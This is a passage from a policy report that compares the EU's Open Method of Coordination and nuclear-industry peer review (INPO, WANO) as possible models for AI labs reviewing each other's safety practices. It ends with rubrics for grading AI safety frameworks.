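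Casey and Gold (2005) examined the first three years of labour-market peer reviews, 1999 to 2001. They asked how much the reviewers felt they had learned and whether they thought any part of the programmes could transfer to their own countries. EU countries had come to adopt some of the same labour-market targets, but Casey and Gold found little evidence of systematic learning or of serious attempts to copy what the reviewers had seen. They suggest that organisations generally learn badly, and that reviewers saw the cultural and institutional differences between countries as too large.

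The later study of the Social OMC was slightly more encouraging. It found that visiting countries had adopted part of a reviewed practice in four of the ten cases. All four transfers concerned procedure, such as how a government organises a policy, rather than the policy's substance. Three were between countries that already had similar programmes. The study could link only two improvements in host countries to a review, in an Irish forum on social exclusion and a Norwegian employment programme, and it described both as very modest. The Commission paid for the study, and one of the two institutes that carried it out specialises in the OMC, so neither had an obvious reason to play down the effects.

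Zeitlin lists more policy changes. In Sabato's summary, the Employment Strategy may have contributed to measures to get unemployed people back into work in France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands, to French and German reforms of taxes and benefits, and to efforts in Denmark and Sweden to reduce gender and ethnic segregation at work. Sabato concludes from the wider literature that direct influence on specific programmes was more limited than influence on thinking and agendas.

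In their conference paper *The (In)Effectiveness of the European Employment Strategy*, Copeland and ter Haar (2011) tried to go beyond case studies by counting policy measures. They read the reform programmes that ten governments submitted from 2005 to 2009 and recorded every measure that fell under one of the employment guidelines. They classified each by its legal form, from discussion papers to legislation, and by how much it changed. Of the 516 measures that altered existing policy or introduced something new, 264 were legislation. They call this "shallow" compliance, because a government may have been doing what it wanted to do anyway.

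The test for "deep" compliance was whether a country had adopted at least one measure in a policy area where the Council had given it a recommendation between 2007 and 2009.

| Country | Measures adopted, 2005–09 | Areas with a recommendation, 2007–09 | Areas in which the country then acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 99 | 6 | 4 |
| Slovenia | 82 | 7 | 5 |
| Netherlands | 78 | 4 | 3 |
| Latvia | 64 | 8 | 4 |
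| Sweden | 49 | 5 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 3 | 3 |
| Italy | 32 | 7 | 4 |
| Poland | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| Czech Republic | 26 | 9 | 3 |
| Germany | 22 | 6 | 1 |

Together the ten countries acted in 35 of the 61 areas where they had received a recommendation, or 57%. The paper doesn't compare this with how often governments acted overall, but its figures allow a rough comparison. Over the full five years, governments adopted at least one measure in about 62% of all combinations of country and policy area, with or without a recommendation. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the periods differ and the Council aimed its recommendations at weak spots, but they give no clear sign that a recommendation made action more likely.

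Copeland and ter Haar also interviewed four EU officials about how the recommendations were written. Commission staff drafted them, but their superiors then made the wording and the number of recommendations more even across countries, so that the worst performers received only one or two more a year than the best. Governments could negotiate with the Commission over their own recommendations as often as they liked, and each had an informal veto over the final document. One official said the agreed version always differed greatly from the first draft. Governments had therefore often already agreed to do what the recommendations called for.

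The 2011 paper left open whether all this was a success, since the OMC was supposed to let countries find their own way. *A toothless bite* (2013), Copeland and ter Haar's published article, concludes more bluntly that governments rarely moved beyond their national priorities and that the strategy was "a weak governance tool".

Borrás and Radaelli (2010), in *Recalibrating the Open Method of Coordination*, reviewed the literature across policy fields, starting from 52 journal articles that other scholars had cited at least once. They looked for effects on national policy, on ideas at EU level, on EU law, and on networks and participation, and found a mixed record. They attributed most of the problems to governments using the method for one purpose with tools designed for another.

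There is much less evidence about outcomes, such as whether more people found work or left poverty. The Commission's study followed the effects of reviews only as far as changes in national practice, and Copeland and ter Haar stopped at the adoption of measures. Neither shows that the OMC created jobs. It may have done so, but the employment rate depends on so many other factors that even a considerable effect would be hard to detect.

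### Why the effects are hard to attribute

Much of the evidence comes from governments' own accounts. Copeland and ter Haar relied on national reform programmes, in which governments had an incentive to appear compliant. Earlier researchers they cite found that governments recycled existing national programmes, stressed whatever matched European priorities and disguised the rest. Copeland and ter Haar tried to correct for this by excluding vague intentions and assigning each measure to a single year, but they could not correct for reforms that a government had planned before it read the guidelines. Ministers who already wanted a reform could even use a recommendation to win the support they needed at home.

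Interviews can understate a review's influence as well as overstate it. In the Commission's study, some participants made bold claims about what a review had achieved, while others denied that it had influenced anything. The researchers accepted a claim of impact only if it included a plausible link between the people who attended and the people in charge of the reform. They checked denials with several sources, because some officials have an interest in denying any EU influence. Many participants had also retired, changed jobs or forgotten the details.

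Economic shocks distort the count further. More than a third of the British measures in Copeland and ter Haar's data concerned guideline 23, which includes improving skills. Most of these date from 2009 and look like a response to the recession. Germany, by contrast, appears inactive partly because it had reformed its employment services under the Hartz laws before the count began. Scoring countries by the number of new measures makes governments that acted early look inactive.

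Researchers have tried to deal with this by tracing individual cases. Zeitlin recommends following the OMC's influence through particular debates and decisions, alongside other possible causes. Kröger (2009), in *The Open Method of Coordination*, advises studying guidelines, indicators, peer reviews and recommendations separately, as Sabato then did with the meetings. This approach produces believable accounts, but usually of a few cases that may not be typical. Researchers could rarely compare participating countries with similar non-participants, because every member state took part.

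AI labs also revise their frameworks for many reasons, so it will be hard to tell which changes a peer review caused. The organiser could remove some of this doubt with little effort by asking each lab to give a third party a list of its planned changes before the review starts. The EU studies had no such record.

### The criticisms and the replies

The most common complaint is that governments had little reason to take part seriously. They faced no penalty for ignoring the method, and they could soften the recommendations addressed to them. In Copeland and ter Haar's data, the two governments that did least under the general guidelines, Germany and the Czech Republic, also did least about their recommendations, so the method seemed to work worst on the countries that most needed pushing.

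Lelie and Vanhercke answer that critics have looked for pressure from Brussels, when the more important pressure came from inside each country. Ministries, regional governments and charities used European indicators and comparisons to argue for changes they already wanted. Lelie and Vanhercke call this "creative appropriation" and report growing agreement that it is the OMC's strongest influence on social policy. They also point out that the method was not always as soft as it looked, because the rules of the European Social Fund, which pays for employment and inclusion projects, referred to it. This is a good reply, but if the influence depends on people who already want reform, the method will do little where there are no such people or where they have no power.

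Critics also objected to who took part. Casey and Gold ended with reservations about "a relatively exclusive process". The Social Protection Committee's reviews were closed to outside groups, and countries' answers to its thematic questionnaires normally stayed unpublished. The national press hardly ever mentioned even the more open meetings. Defenders note that the Commission funded networks of charities and other groups to follow the Social OMC, twelve of them on social inclusion in 2010, and that some ran their own reviews. When Britain hosted a meeting in 2004 on its strategy for people sleeping rough, FEANTSA, a federation of homelessness organisations, sent its members a questionnaire on the same strategy and published their verdict. But after the Commission merged the programme's website into its own, minutes and agendas of some meetings disappeared from view. Lelie and Vanhercke report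 this loss themselves, but they are close to the process they defend. Lelie is a Belgian social security official, and Vanhercke works at the European Social Observatory.

The indicators also drew criticism, because officials had picked ones they could agree on and already had data for. The first set on social inclusion, in 2001, concentrated on income and work and largely neglected housing and health. Its main poverty measure counted people whose income was low compared with the median in their own country, so after the EU expanded in 2004, some countries with little inequality came out among the best performers despite their low standard of living. Lelie and Vanhercke reply that critics who wanted cleverer indicators missed the point, since the achievement was to get every government to accept the same ones. Without common indicators, meetings would have turned into endless arguments about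 definitions and data. Governments also corrected the set over time, and in 2009 they added a measure of material deprivation, which counts people who lack at least three of nine items, such as adequate heating or a week's holiday away from home.

That is a fair answer, and the poverty example shows revision working as experimentalists hope. But the revision came five years after the enlargement that exposed the problem. Because governments had to agree, they also had influence over how results were presented. Denmark, for instance, got a second poverty figure in the rankings, calculated the way it preferred. When the Social Protection Committee graded countries on child poverty in 2008, the foreword said that it had not used the indicators to "name and shame".

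For an experimentalist, the most important criticism is Borrás and Radaelli's argument that targets, detailed prescriptions and monitoring from above hindered the OMC's potential for experiment. If every government must raise the same number by the same date, each has less reason to try something unfamiliar or to question whether the number measures the right thing. But the method was also poor at securing convergence, because it had weak means of dealing with governments that didn't do their part.

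Supporters say targets make vague goals concrete and increase political commitment, which is why the Commission promoted them. In the Social OMC, countries set their own national targets, and governments could not agree on an EU-wide target until 2010. Borrás and Radaelli would keep targets in some cases, choosing tools according to how uncertain the solution is and how much each country's policy affects the others. To promote learning, they recommend repeated reviews of a single theme, databases of what countries have tried, and better indicators. To promote convergence, they recommend tighter reporting, independent evaluation of national reports, and stronger pressure on countries that lag behind.

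### Under the European Semester

The OMC lost much of its separate identity after 2010. The EU responded to the financial crisis by creating the European Semester, a yearly joint review of national budgets and economic policies, and the Employment Strategy became part of it. *Formulating EU employment policy in times of New Economic Governance*, a 2018 paper, reports that only four employment guidelines remained, down from ten in 2006. Countries still receive employment recommendations, but the EU takes the economic policies reviewed alongside them more seriously. The budget rules can lead to fines for euro countries, while the employment guidelines carry no fine of their own.

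Some researchers wondered whether the stronger machinery would give the Employment Strategy more force, and with what drawbacks. Copeland and ter Haar (2016) set out to test this in *More Effective, Less Desirable*, noting that budgetary discipline had become the EU's first priority. A recommendation whose real purpose is to reduce a deficit does not advance employment policy, even if it is effective.

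The Social OMC came close to disappearing in the same period. In 2011 governments agreed to continue and reinvigorate it, and Lelie and Vanhercke think they did so partly to balance the EU's talk of social protection as a cost. Their decision is some evidence that they found the process useful, but they may also have kept it because it was harmless.

The peer review meetings still take place. According to the European Centre for Social Welfare Policy and Research, the Commission's contractors organised around a hundred peer reviews and similar events on employment and social policy between 2016 and 2021, and a further contract covers 2022 to 2026. The meetings began as part of an alternative way of governing and are now a routine service within a larger system of economic supervision.

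### Where labs resemble member states

None of these studies covers companies, so any lesson for AI labs is an inference. Labs most resemble governments in how they behave towards one another. Both write their own reports and can choose what to include, and both prefer to present successes and dislike rankings. A reviewer who expects to be reviewed next year has a reason to be polite. A lab that could choose the subject of its review would probably offer its best safeguard, so an organiser who wanted to learn about weak safeguards would have to set the topic.

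People inside labs could also use a comparison in internal arguments. A safety team that has failed to persuade its managers to pay for stronger security might do better with evidence that two rivals already have it. This would be creative appropriation inside a company, and it might well be the main way peer review changed anything. As in the EU, it would have the least effect where the people using it are weakest, which here means labs with weak safety teams.

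Most of the differences suggest that peer review would work less well among labs. A treaty obliged member states to report, the Commission had staff to read the reports, each country had independent experts, and a statistical office supplied comparable figures. The OMC achieved modest results with all this support, which a voluntary arrangement among labs would lack at the start. Labs could also leave more easily than a country can leave the EU. When a government has a poor record on child poverty, opposition parties, unions and charities can quote the figures against it at the next election. A lab answers mainly to its investors, customers and staff, who may care more about how capable its models are than about its safety framework.

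Site visits were among the parts of the EU reviews that worked best, but commercial rivalry would also limit what visitors to an AI lab could see. Copying a job-training scheme takes nothing from the country that invented it, so hosts could let foreign officials walk round and question the staff. A lab that let a competitor's engineers inspect its safeguards would reveal information about its products, and a leak could help attackers.

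The Open Method was also slow. The Employment Strategy moved from yearly to three-year cycles, and the social indicators took years to correct. Labs rewrite their frameworks much faster, so a review on the EU's timetable would often come too late.

Labs may find it easier to adopt each other's practices than EU countries did. Foreign reviewers often decided that a policy would not work at home because their laws, budgets or welfare systems were too different. Labs build similar models, hire from the same pool of people and face many of the same attacks, so a testing method that works at one has a better chance of working at another. Labs might also start with procedures, such as how a lab reports an incident or who must approve a release, because these were what EU countries copied.

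## How nuclear operators review one another

Since the early 1980s, American nuclear power companies have inspected one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit they set up in 1979 after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Operators around the world set up a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. INPO gives a plant a score, tells the company's chief executive and comes back to see what has changed, whereas governments in the EU's Open Method could forget a review once it was over. INPO is probably the best precedent for peer review among AI labs, but it depends on supports that labs mostly lack.

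### How INPO works

INPO describes its methods in part of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), published by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO, which has 22 members. Their dues fund its budget of about $110 million a year, and chief executives from member companies sit on its board. INPO has around 375 staff, including people on loan from member companies for 18 to 24 months, who make up about a third of its technical workforce. It also expected about 650 people from the industry to join its teams for short visits in 2025.

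INPO and the industry write the standards together. The standards go beyond what the law requires and cover 15 areas of a plant's work. Supporting guidance explains how a plant might meet them but does not prescribe particular methods.

Members must also report what goes wrong. They must tell INPO about the most urgent events within six business days and send a full account of routine ones within 90 days. INPO analyses members' accounts and sends other plants what they need to know in its own reports, which have four levels of seriousness. Every member must follow the recommendations in reports at the top two levels.

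INPO's response to damaged fuel rods shows how a standard changes. In 2017 and 2018, teams of one INPO specialist and two people from other companies visited plants where rods had recently failed. They recorded what had caused the failures and what repairs each plant was trying. INPO reported the pattern to the industry in mid-2018, and a year later it issued a new standard for preventing failures caused by debris. This is very close to the experimentalist cycle, except that members have less discretion because they cannot decline the most serious recommendations.

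### One review from start to finish

A plant gets a full WANO peer review about every four years, and INPO makes a smaller visit halfway between reviews. A full review usually involves 18 to 25 experts. Before the full team arrives, analysts study the data the plant submits every month, and some reviewers may watch the staff during a busy period, such as a refuelling shutdown. The team also watches control-room crews handle mock emergencies in a simulator.

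*Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) describes how a team turns its notes into findings. Reviewers record specific things they have seen that fall short of the plant's or the industry's standards. They discuss each one until they agree on how much it matters, then group the observations under a few headings. They keep the plant's staff informed throughout, partly to win their trust. Most reviewers rely on their own experience, without an explicit theory of what makes a plant safe. Wahlström and colleagues see this as both a strength and a weakness, because reviewers arrive without preconceptions but have no clear rule for what should count as an observation.

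When the gap is large enough, INPO writes up an "area for improvement" that sets out the problem and its causes, as INPO executive Jeff Place explained to Gallier (2026) in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*. INPO also scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The company's chief executive hears the results at an exit meeting. The team often adds impressions it cannot yet prove, so that the company can act before the plant's performance suffers.

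The company remains responsible for fixing the problem, and INPO checks that it has. Between visits, INPO sorts stations into tiers by how well they perform and how likely they are to keep performing that well. In January 2026, just under 70% were in the tier that needs the least attention. Stations in the bottom tier get a recovery plan and much closer supervision. If a company still doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive goes to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

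### Peach Bottom

In the 1980s Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom nuclear station in Pennsylvania, would not accept INPO's findings. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent a long letter about the station to a committee of the company's board. Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

According to the letter, INPO's reviewers found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the company's top two executives. INPO brought the next review forward to December 1985 and gave the plant a score of 5. The executives were so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO sent the chief executive a special letter. A small team went back in April 1986. Pate also met the executives privately that month, after operators had mishandled the reactor's control rods and INPO had learned that they hadn't been trained on similar events at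 other plants. The score improved slightly to 4 in October 1986.

In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. People the company interviewed afterwards described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone was asleep. INPO had been right about the weak supervision but apparently did not know how bad things were. The NRC found out from General Electric engineers the company had hired to make the operators more professional. The engineers had first told the company's management, without success.

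INPO reviewed the plant again that September, found many of the same problems and gave it another rating of 5. At the exit meeting, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him all this when the company had just reorganised. In a letter, Pate blamed headquarters, noting that operators and plant managers had lost their positions while nobody in the corporate organisation appeared to have been held accountable. He asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC. By the following August, the company had a new chief executive.

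INPO had identified the underlying problem more than two years before the shutdown, but its warnings were not enough to get it fixed. Pate's choice of recipients suggests where he thought the pressure had to come from.

### Why companies respond to a bad score

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* is the main history of INPO's early years. Rees calls the system "communitarian regulation" and argues that, contrary to conventional wisdom, industry self-regulation can be remarkably effective. The companies are hostages because an accident at any plant would hurt all of them. The Three Mile Island accident halted nuclear development in the United States, even for companies that had done nothing wrong. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany decided to close its reactors.

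American law also makes operators share some of the cost of an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator buys liability insurance for its own site. If an accident causes more damage than that insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute to the rest, whoever was at fault. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell (1987) put the total cover at about $660 million, and it has since grown to around $16 billion.

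Reddy argues in an essay on insurance and AI that a serious accident could cost far more than any operator owns. If each company pays only for its own accidents, spending more on safety does nothing to reduce its expected bill once the damage is large enough to bankrupt it. A pool gives other companies a financial reason to care about the same plant. The engineer and blogger Devanney overstates the law's role in calling the Act a "suicide pact" that led directly to INPO. Congress had introduced the shared payments in 1975, but the companies did not set up INPO until they had seen a real accident. The Act also caps the industry's total liability, so the incentive runs out for the worst disasters.

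Insurance for the plants themselves adds a more routine pressure. Many operators insure one another through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and have told INPO to give the insurer their evaluation reports. INPO says the evaluation results affect premiums. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

Chief executives also put pressure on one another directly. They meet several times a year and must attend the meeting on plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*. Those with poorly performing plants must explain to the others what went wrong and what they are doing about it. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear station but knew less about its coal plants.

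All this is backed by the NRC's power to close a plant. INPO and the NRC work separately, and INPO normally leaves companies to report their own breaches of the rules. If a company does not, INPO must make sure that the NRC finds out. The NRC also relies on INPO's system for accrediting training programmes. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told Camacho (2026) in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". It is easier for INPO to be this intrusive when companies know that the alternative is a regulator with legal powers.

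### Performance since 1980

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island. By 2010, they had run more than 90% of the time for three years, and INPO now reports a median above 93%. It also reports that workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents are near their lowest levels ever, and that unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer. But emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two record-low years, and INPO traced many of them to a few types of equipment.

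Nobody can say how much of this large improvement INPO caused, because every American nuclear operator joined, leaving no similar plants for comparison. The NRC also tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island, operators gained decades of experience, and some of the worst plants closed. Deregulation and the consolidation of ownership came later and were together associated with a 10% increase in operating efficiency. Camacho mentions 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns, but any such model depends on an assumption about how the plants would have performed without INPO.

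Running time also measures reliability more than safety. The two often go together, because many faults that stop a reactor could also start an accident. But a manager can keep running time high for a while by putting off a needed shutdown.

The absence of another American meltdown since Three Mile Island is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because quite different levels of risk could have produced the same record. About a hundred American reactors have run for some 45 years since then, or roughly 4,500 reactor-years. If the chance of a meltdown were one in 10,000 per reactor per year, the most likely result would be no meltdowns. If the risk were five times higher, there would still be about a one in ten chance of none.

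### What competition did to safety

AI labs compete much harder than electricity companies did when INPO began. Most American utilities then had local monopolies, and state regulators set their prices. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that relied on selling power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

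Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at those that were not. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected both groups. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors also produced more electricity. In a shorter article, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, Hausman (2014) suggests that safety improved because plant managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents, since an idle reactor has no electricity to sell.

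Lei and Tsai (2019) reanalyzed the part of this research that used unplanned emergency shutdowns in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. After they corrected what they saw as problems with the data and method, the effect was much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither found that competition made it worse.

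This is reassuring about competition among companies that already review one another. Every plant in the study, whether or not it had been sold, was subject to INPO and the NRC, so the study doesn't show what would have happened if fierce competitors had tried to set up INPO from scratch.

### What the reviewers missed

Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, says six stations prove that INPO has failed repeatedly: Cook, LaSalle, Clinton, Crystal River, Millstone and Salem. All of them had reactors out of service for a year or more in the 1990s. Morris, whose company owned Cook, praised INPO warmly in 2010. Cook may have improved a great deal by then, but Lochbaum's list is hard to reconcile with the idea that peer pressure reliably stops a decline. Because INPO's reports are confidential, outsiders usually can't tell whether its reviewers missed a problem or warned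 a company that ignored them.

A more alarming case came in March 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. In that spot, only an inner lining less than a centimetre thick held in the high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years, through INPO visits and NRC inspections. The company had also persuaded the NRC to let it run the plant for several weeks past the regulator's deadline for an inspection.

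In 2003, after several leaks had corroded reactor parts, INPO launched a programme of special visits to look for this kind of damage. Experimentalists would recognise this as learning from a near miss. But INPO had been operating for more than twenty years by then, and Davis-Besse remained a near miss partly through luck.

Fukushima exposed a different weakness in WANO's reviews, which began in 1991 and had covered about half the world's nuclear plants by early 2000. WANO reviewed a plant only at the plant's request, always kept the results confidential, and treated the station manager as its customer. Reviewers chose areas that matched managers' responsibilities and concentrated on what they could see people doing. This is a good way to find careless maintenance but a poor way to find out that a sea wall is too low for a rare tsunami, because the staff may be doing everything correctly.

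WANO says it has since moved to a review every four years, with a follow-up after two, and that it examines how decisions at company headquarters affect safety. But operators also have to believe that another country's accident applies to them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* notes that a common reaction abroad after a nuclear accident is "we don't build our reactors that way".

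### Secrecy and reviews between governments

INPO considers confidentiality essential because plant staff would not speak frankly if their words might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Members may not share its reports with outsiders or use them to gain a competitive advantage. Wahlström and colleagues support this argument by pointing to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body that also sends teams to nuclear plants. Governments arrange these visits and the results often become public, so the reports tend to be diplomatic. Secrecy alone does not produce candour, however, since the EU's closed committee meetings were not especially searching.

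Washington's *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* distinguishes these inspections from peer review between governments. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994 and in force since 1996, each government reports on how it meets the treaty's obligations. Other governments study the report and discuss it at a meeting in Vienna.

| Review | What the reviewers examine | How it starts | Who learns the results |
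|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | A plant, on site | Duty of membership | The company and often its insurer |
| WANO before Fukushima | A plant, on site | The plant asks | The plant and WANO |
| IAEA safety mission | A plant, on site | The government asks | Often the public |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | A government's report | Treaty duty | Other governments, and the public where a government publishes |

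Washington thought in 1997 that collegial review could encourage countries to follow international standards if combined with peer pressure and public scrutiny. The Convention at least makes reporting compulsory, whereas IAEA missions generally depend on an invitation. But governments are reluctant to strengthen it. The Vienna Declaration, which they agreed on in 2015 after Fukushima, restated the Convention's aims of preventing accidents and limiting their effects but set no new requirements. The Convention resembles the Open Method more than it resembles INPO. If governments reviewed one another's supervision of AI labs, they would probably get similar results, and they would still need someone to inspect the labs.

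### Startups that hesitate to join

INPO's membership looks less secure now that new companies want to build reactors. In April 2026 Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo hoped to join, and several others said they might. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit, partly because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors.

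Some of this hesitation is reasonable. INPO developed its standards around large conventional plants, and many of the startups will not produce electricity for years. They also have designs to protect, so INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with some of them. More established newcomers, including TerraPower, X-energy and NuScale, are already in the supplier programme. But Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers are more likely to see INPO as red tape because they have not experienced its benefits. They were also founded after Three Mile Island, so they never experienced it as a threat to their own business.

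The NRC plans to reduce inspections at power plants, and Nieh has defended this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That reasoning applies to companies that INPO has visited for decades, but not to a startup that doesn't join INPO.

### The attempt to copy INPO for offshore oil

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven people and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. That August, two INPO officials spoke to the presidential commission investigating the disaster. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said it might recommend a body like INPO for the oil industry, in addition to strong federal regulation. Morris told Claims Journal that if such a body had existed, drilling companies would have shared what they knew about well pressure long before the accident.

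The commission did recommend one in January 2011. It warned against putting the American Petroleum Institute in charge, because the Institute lobbies for the industry and had opposed stricter safety rules. The Institute nevertheless created the Center for Offshore Safety that year and kept it within its own organisation. The Center publishes good practices, collects safety data from its members and accredits the outside firms that audit their safety management systems. This work is useful but closer to certification than to an INPO review, in which working operators score a plant and its chief executive has to face the other chief executives.

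INPO avoids lobbying because it thinks promoting nuclear power would damage its credibility. The oil companies also had weaker reasons to accept intrusive review. They had no equivalent of the Price-Anderson pool, and they competed for drilling sites using geological knowledge they wanted to keep secret. They shared some of the damage from the spill, because the government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for every company, but the suspension lasted only months. The spill and INPO's example were evidently not enough to produce an equivalent of INPO in the oil industry.

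### Would the same pressures work on AI labs?

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can play an important role in governing frontier AI because the companies have the expertise and resources to deal with new risks. They direct two of their recommendations to national regulators and the rest to industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading labs. Although labs have the expertise, it is less clear that they face the pressures that made nuclear companies use theirs to review one another.

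AI labs share only part of the damage from one another's accidents. A catastrophe at one lab would probably hurt them all, but the Hugging Face break-in did not stop AI development the way Three Mile Island stopped nuclear development. Rivals can also tell themselves that they build their models differently. And a lab may gain the customers that a careless competitor loses, whereas nuclear operators were local monopolies and gained nothing from an accident at someone else's reactor.

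The labs have no pooled liability either. Legal scholars have studied nuclear law as a model for governing AI, particularly its rules making the operator liable, limiting the amount and requiring insurance or government backing, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field. A legislature could create a pool for frontier labs. If it had only about five members, each lab would owe a large share of any payment and so would have a strong reason to inspect the others. But the pool would hold less money than one with a hundred reactors. It would also be harder to decide when the pool should pay, because an attacker may have used several models, stolen software and ordinary textbooks, whereas radiation comes from a known plant.

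The Institute for Law & AI explains that insurers would have good reasons to press for safety. Lower risks allow them to charge less and win more customers, and once they have sold a policy, every accident avoided saves them money. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and install devices that monitor driving. But car insurers can learn from frequent crashes, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Nuclear insurers also had few disasters to learn from, but they could use INPO's reports instead. AI labs might therefore need a credible review before they could get affordable insurance, so insurers could not be relied on to start that review.

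Pressure among chief executives would be the hardest part to reproduce. RAND's study of AI security lists competitive pressures among the difficulties with voluntary commitments. Nuclear companies share safety information freely because it rarely helps a rival win customers, but a lab that admits to a failed safeguard may help a competitor. Hausman's explanation for the sold reactors does not fully apply to labs, because they earn money by releasing better models early as well as by keeping their services running. It may apply to failures that interrupt service, such as a break-in that forces a lab to take its model offline. Labs would probably be most willing to help one another with failures of this kind.

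AI labs also face weaker regulators than nuclear operators do. The EU can fine labs, but no American agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors. A lab that ignored the equivalent of a 5 would have less to fear than Philadelphia Electric, which still resisted change for years.

INPO's system for sharing incidents looks easier for AI labs to copy than its scores. Labs could tell one another about a break-in or a safeguard that testers had defeated without first agreeing on how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. Like INPO, they could set short deadlines for urgent events and require every member to act on the most serious lessons. Researchers are already studying how nuclear power and aviation report accidents and near misses to see what could apply to AI.

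Labs would need a neutral body to receive the reports, since few would send them straight to a competitor. The leading labs could easily afford a budget like INPO's $110 million, but they would have more trouble finding experienced people whom they all trusted. Borrowing engineers from the labs could help, as borrowing staff does at INPO, if the engineers worked under strict confidentiality and did not review their employer's closest rival. The body could keep the details of each lab's failure private and send only the lesson to the others, as INPO does with its plants.

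## Scoring safety frameworks against a common standard

INPO's reviewers watch a nuclear plant's staff at work before scoring the plant, but people who score AI safety frameworks usually have only the published documents, which cover different risks in different terms. To compare them, a scorer lists what a good framework should contain, decides how much each item matters, and marks every framework against the list. Outsiders can do this kind of benchmarking without the labs' permission.

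### How a document becomes a score

The first attempts to score companies' safety policies used lists of practices from government. Before the AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues checked company statements against 42 practices that the British government had proposed. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes this work and proposes a rubric with seven criteria in three groups.

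| Group | Criterion | What the grader judges |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Whether it allows for uncertainty, for example with safety margins |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard the commitments are to meet |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely the company is to meet them |
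| Adherence | Empowerment | Whether the responsible staff have enough resources and independence |
| Assurance | Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Whether third parties review the framework and its use |

Twenty-one more specific questions help graders apply the criteria. They grade a framework on each criterion from A, where any further improvement would be marginal, to F, where almost everything needs work. The grades could come from a survey of independent experts, an audit with access to confidential documents, or a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, read one another's anonymous reasons, discuss them at a workshop and grade again. Alaga and colleagues illustrated the rubric with five invented frameworks and did not grade any real ones.

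They also advised against a single overall grade, because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it got an A for everything else. For people who want a total, they suggested multiplying the results for the three groups, so that a very low result in one drags down the total. Their sample formula also multiplies each group by a weight, but as written, those weights would change every company's total by the same factor and so would not affect the ranking.

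SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, publishes total scores for safety frameworks. Its study, by Stelling and colleagues, divides the four parts of a complete framework into 65 criteria. A grader scores the framework on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% for a topic it never mentions and 50% for a reasonably detailed treatment with important gaps. Firm commitments, such as "we will", score higher than tentative ones, such as "we may consider".

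One criterion, for example, requires a company to state clearly the most risk it is willing to accept. Meta got 75% because it listed the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent in each area. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the term.

The graders then combine the marks, weighting each criterion by how important they think it is. The study's four dimensions each count for a quarter of the total. Anthropic got 26% for risk identification, 21% for risk analysis and evaluation, 41% for risk treatment and 49% for risk governance, which average to 34%.

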